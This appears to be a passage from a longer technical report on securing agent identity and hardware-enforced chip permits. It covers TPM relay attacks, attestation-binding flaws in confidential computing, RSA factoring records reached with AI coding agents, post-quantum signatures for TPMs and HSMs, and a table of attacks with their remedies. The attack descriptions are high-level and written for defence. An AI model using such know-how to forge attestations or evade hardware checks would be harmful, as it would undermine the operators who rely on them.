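In a relay attack, a server presents another machine's attestation as its own, so the attacker doesn't have to break a chip. Suppose an operator issues agent identity certificates only to servers whose TPM register holds 27, the value for an unaltered kernel. An attacker owns host-42, which runs an altered kernel, and host-43, which doesn't. When the verifier sends host-42 a nonce, host-42 forwards it to host-43, whose TPM signs a genuine quote for 27, and host-42 returns that quote to the verifier. The signature is valid and the nonce is fresh, but the quote describes host-43.

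Timing the response would rarely reveal that an attestation request had been relayed to a TPM in another server. A discrete TPM takes about a third of a second to make an RSA signature, and relaying the request to another server in the same building adds less than a millisecond.

The verifier has two better defences. It can check which machine the attestation key belongs to, and refuse host-43's key when it expected host-42's. That requires a list of machines, which a service that accepts any approved server in a cloud doesn't have. The verifier can also issue the certificate only for an identity key that host-43's TPM certifies as its own. Host-42 would then have a certificate for a key it doesn't hold, and would need host-43 for every signature. This defence depends on host-43's approved software refusing to sign for outsiders, so the operator has to include that software in the measurements.

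A related weakness in encrypted connections to trusted execution environments came to light in July 2026. A client checks attestation evidence while setting up such a connection, so that it knows who can read what it sends. SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* summarises research into seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection. None of them prevented an attacker from diverting the client to a compromised machine while the evidence came from a legitimate one. The affected systems included the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately, and one case, CVE-2026-33697, was rated high severity.

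SC Media UK says the cause is that the protocol focuses on which software is running and does too little to check which server is running it. An operator who sends agent 17's identity key to an environment over such a connection could deliver it to the attacker. It is safer to let the environment create the key and send out only the public half. The IETF group writing a standard for these connections now uses formal verification, a way of mathematically proving that a protocol has its intended properties.

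### When the mathematics wears out

All these attacks leave the signature method itself intact. Progress in factoring can eventually break that method, and an attacker then needs only the public key to forge signatures.

In September 2026 the record for factoring an RSA challenge number rose twice in 16 days, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). It had stood at 829 bits since 2020. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896. Both had AI coding agents adapt existing open-source software to run on graphics processors. Weis said many organisations with large fleets of these processors could now break 1024-bit keys.

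The result does not put 2048-bit keys within reach. The standard estimate of the work for the best known method, the number field sieve, grows with the number *n* roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln *n*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *n*)^(2/3)).

| Key length | Work compared with RSA-896 |
|---|---|
| 896 bits | 1 |
| 1024 bits | About 30 times |
| 2048 bits | About 35 billion times |

Faster software and more processors can provide a 30-fold speedup, but a 35-billion-fold speedup would take a better method. An operator should therefore retire any 1024-bit key now, starting with devices that nobody has looked at for years, and can keep using 2048-bit keys while planning to replace them.

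A sufficiently large quantum computer could work out private keys from public ones for both RSA and elliptic curves, so the change that fixes the August 2026 timing flaw would not help. Post-quantum methods rely on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly, but their signatures are larger. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 256 for RSA-2048. The difference is trivial for a stop order, but it is a burden on a TPM with little memory.

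TPMs are only beginning to support these methods, which version 1.85 of the TPM specification added in March 2026. In August the Trusted Computing Group defined a "PQC-ready" TPM as one that meets version 1.07 of its profile for PCs, which sets out what a TPM must support. A "PQC-upgradable" TPM doesn't meet it yet but can receive an update that does. Certification is still to come, according to Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* (2026), so buyers have to ask manufacturers for evidence. Buyers of upgradable TPMs should also ask how the chip checks an update, because if it relies on an RSA signature, someone with a quantum computer could forge one.

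HSMs are easier to replace than TPMs, though Hurst found few certified models with ML-DSA. Because stop keys sign so rarely, they could instead use hash-based signatures, which depend only on the strength of a hash function. One family of these, which includes a method called LMS, draws on a fixed supply of one-time keys. The HSM must never use a one-time key twice, since two signatures from the same key can let an attacker forge a third. Restoring an HSM from an old backup could make it reuse keys. The owner can avoid this by giving each HSM its own share of the one-time keys from the start, which takes more planning than an ordinary backup.

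The public keys hardwired into Petrie's security blocks are the hardest to replace, because the method for checking signatures is hardwired too. If that method failed during the chip's life, anyone able to exploit the failure could sign unlimited permits. A second public key would help if the private key matching the first were stolen, but it would help against this failure only if it used a different method.

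Chip designers could require two signatures, one old and one post-quantum, so that a forger would have to break both. The overhead would be greater than for a TPM, because ML-DSA permits for 10,000 blocks, at 2,420 bytes each, would come to 24 megabytes per chip at every renewal, and each block would need a larger checking circuit. Designers do have one advantage over people who encrypt secrets, because a forged permit is useful only while there are chips that accept it, but data that an eavesdropper records today may still be worth decrypting in twenty years.

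### The attacks compared

The table lists the attacks by the access they need, from software alone to an open case, with attacks on the mathematics last.

| Attack | Access | Result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-6726 (reused memory slot) | Administrator rights | Genuine certificate for a false key, then forged quotes | New check at the certificate authority; TPM update |
| CVE-2026-6727 (RSA timing) | Administrator rights | Same, plus secrets encrypted for the TPM | Elliptic-curve endorsement keys; TPM update and new attestation keys |
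| TPM-Fail | Software on the machine, or a fast network in one case | Private signing key | Intel firmware update; corrected STMicroelectronics chip |
| Relay | A genuine machine that will answer | False machine passes attestation | Check which machine answered; certify only keys in its TPM |
| Reset of a separate TPM | Open case | Registers match approved software | Password in the key's policy; TPM inside the processor |
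| Rollback of a firmware TPM | Open case | Fresh PIN guesses; possibly old policies and counters | AMD firmware update; new Winbond chips; longer PINs |
| faulTPM | Open case for hours | Everything in the TPM | Strong passphrase for disks; newer processor for other keys |
| EUCLEAK | The opened device for minutes | Private signing key | New device, or new firmware where the device accepts it |
| TEE.fail | Open case and administrator rights | Attestation keys and secrets in memory | Physical security now; new memory encryption later |
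| Factoring | Public key and many graphics processors | Private RSA key, up to about 1024 bits | Keys of at least 2048 bits |
| Quantum computer | Public key and a machine large enough | Private RSA or elliptic-curve key | Post-quantum signatures |
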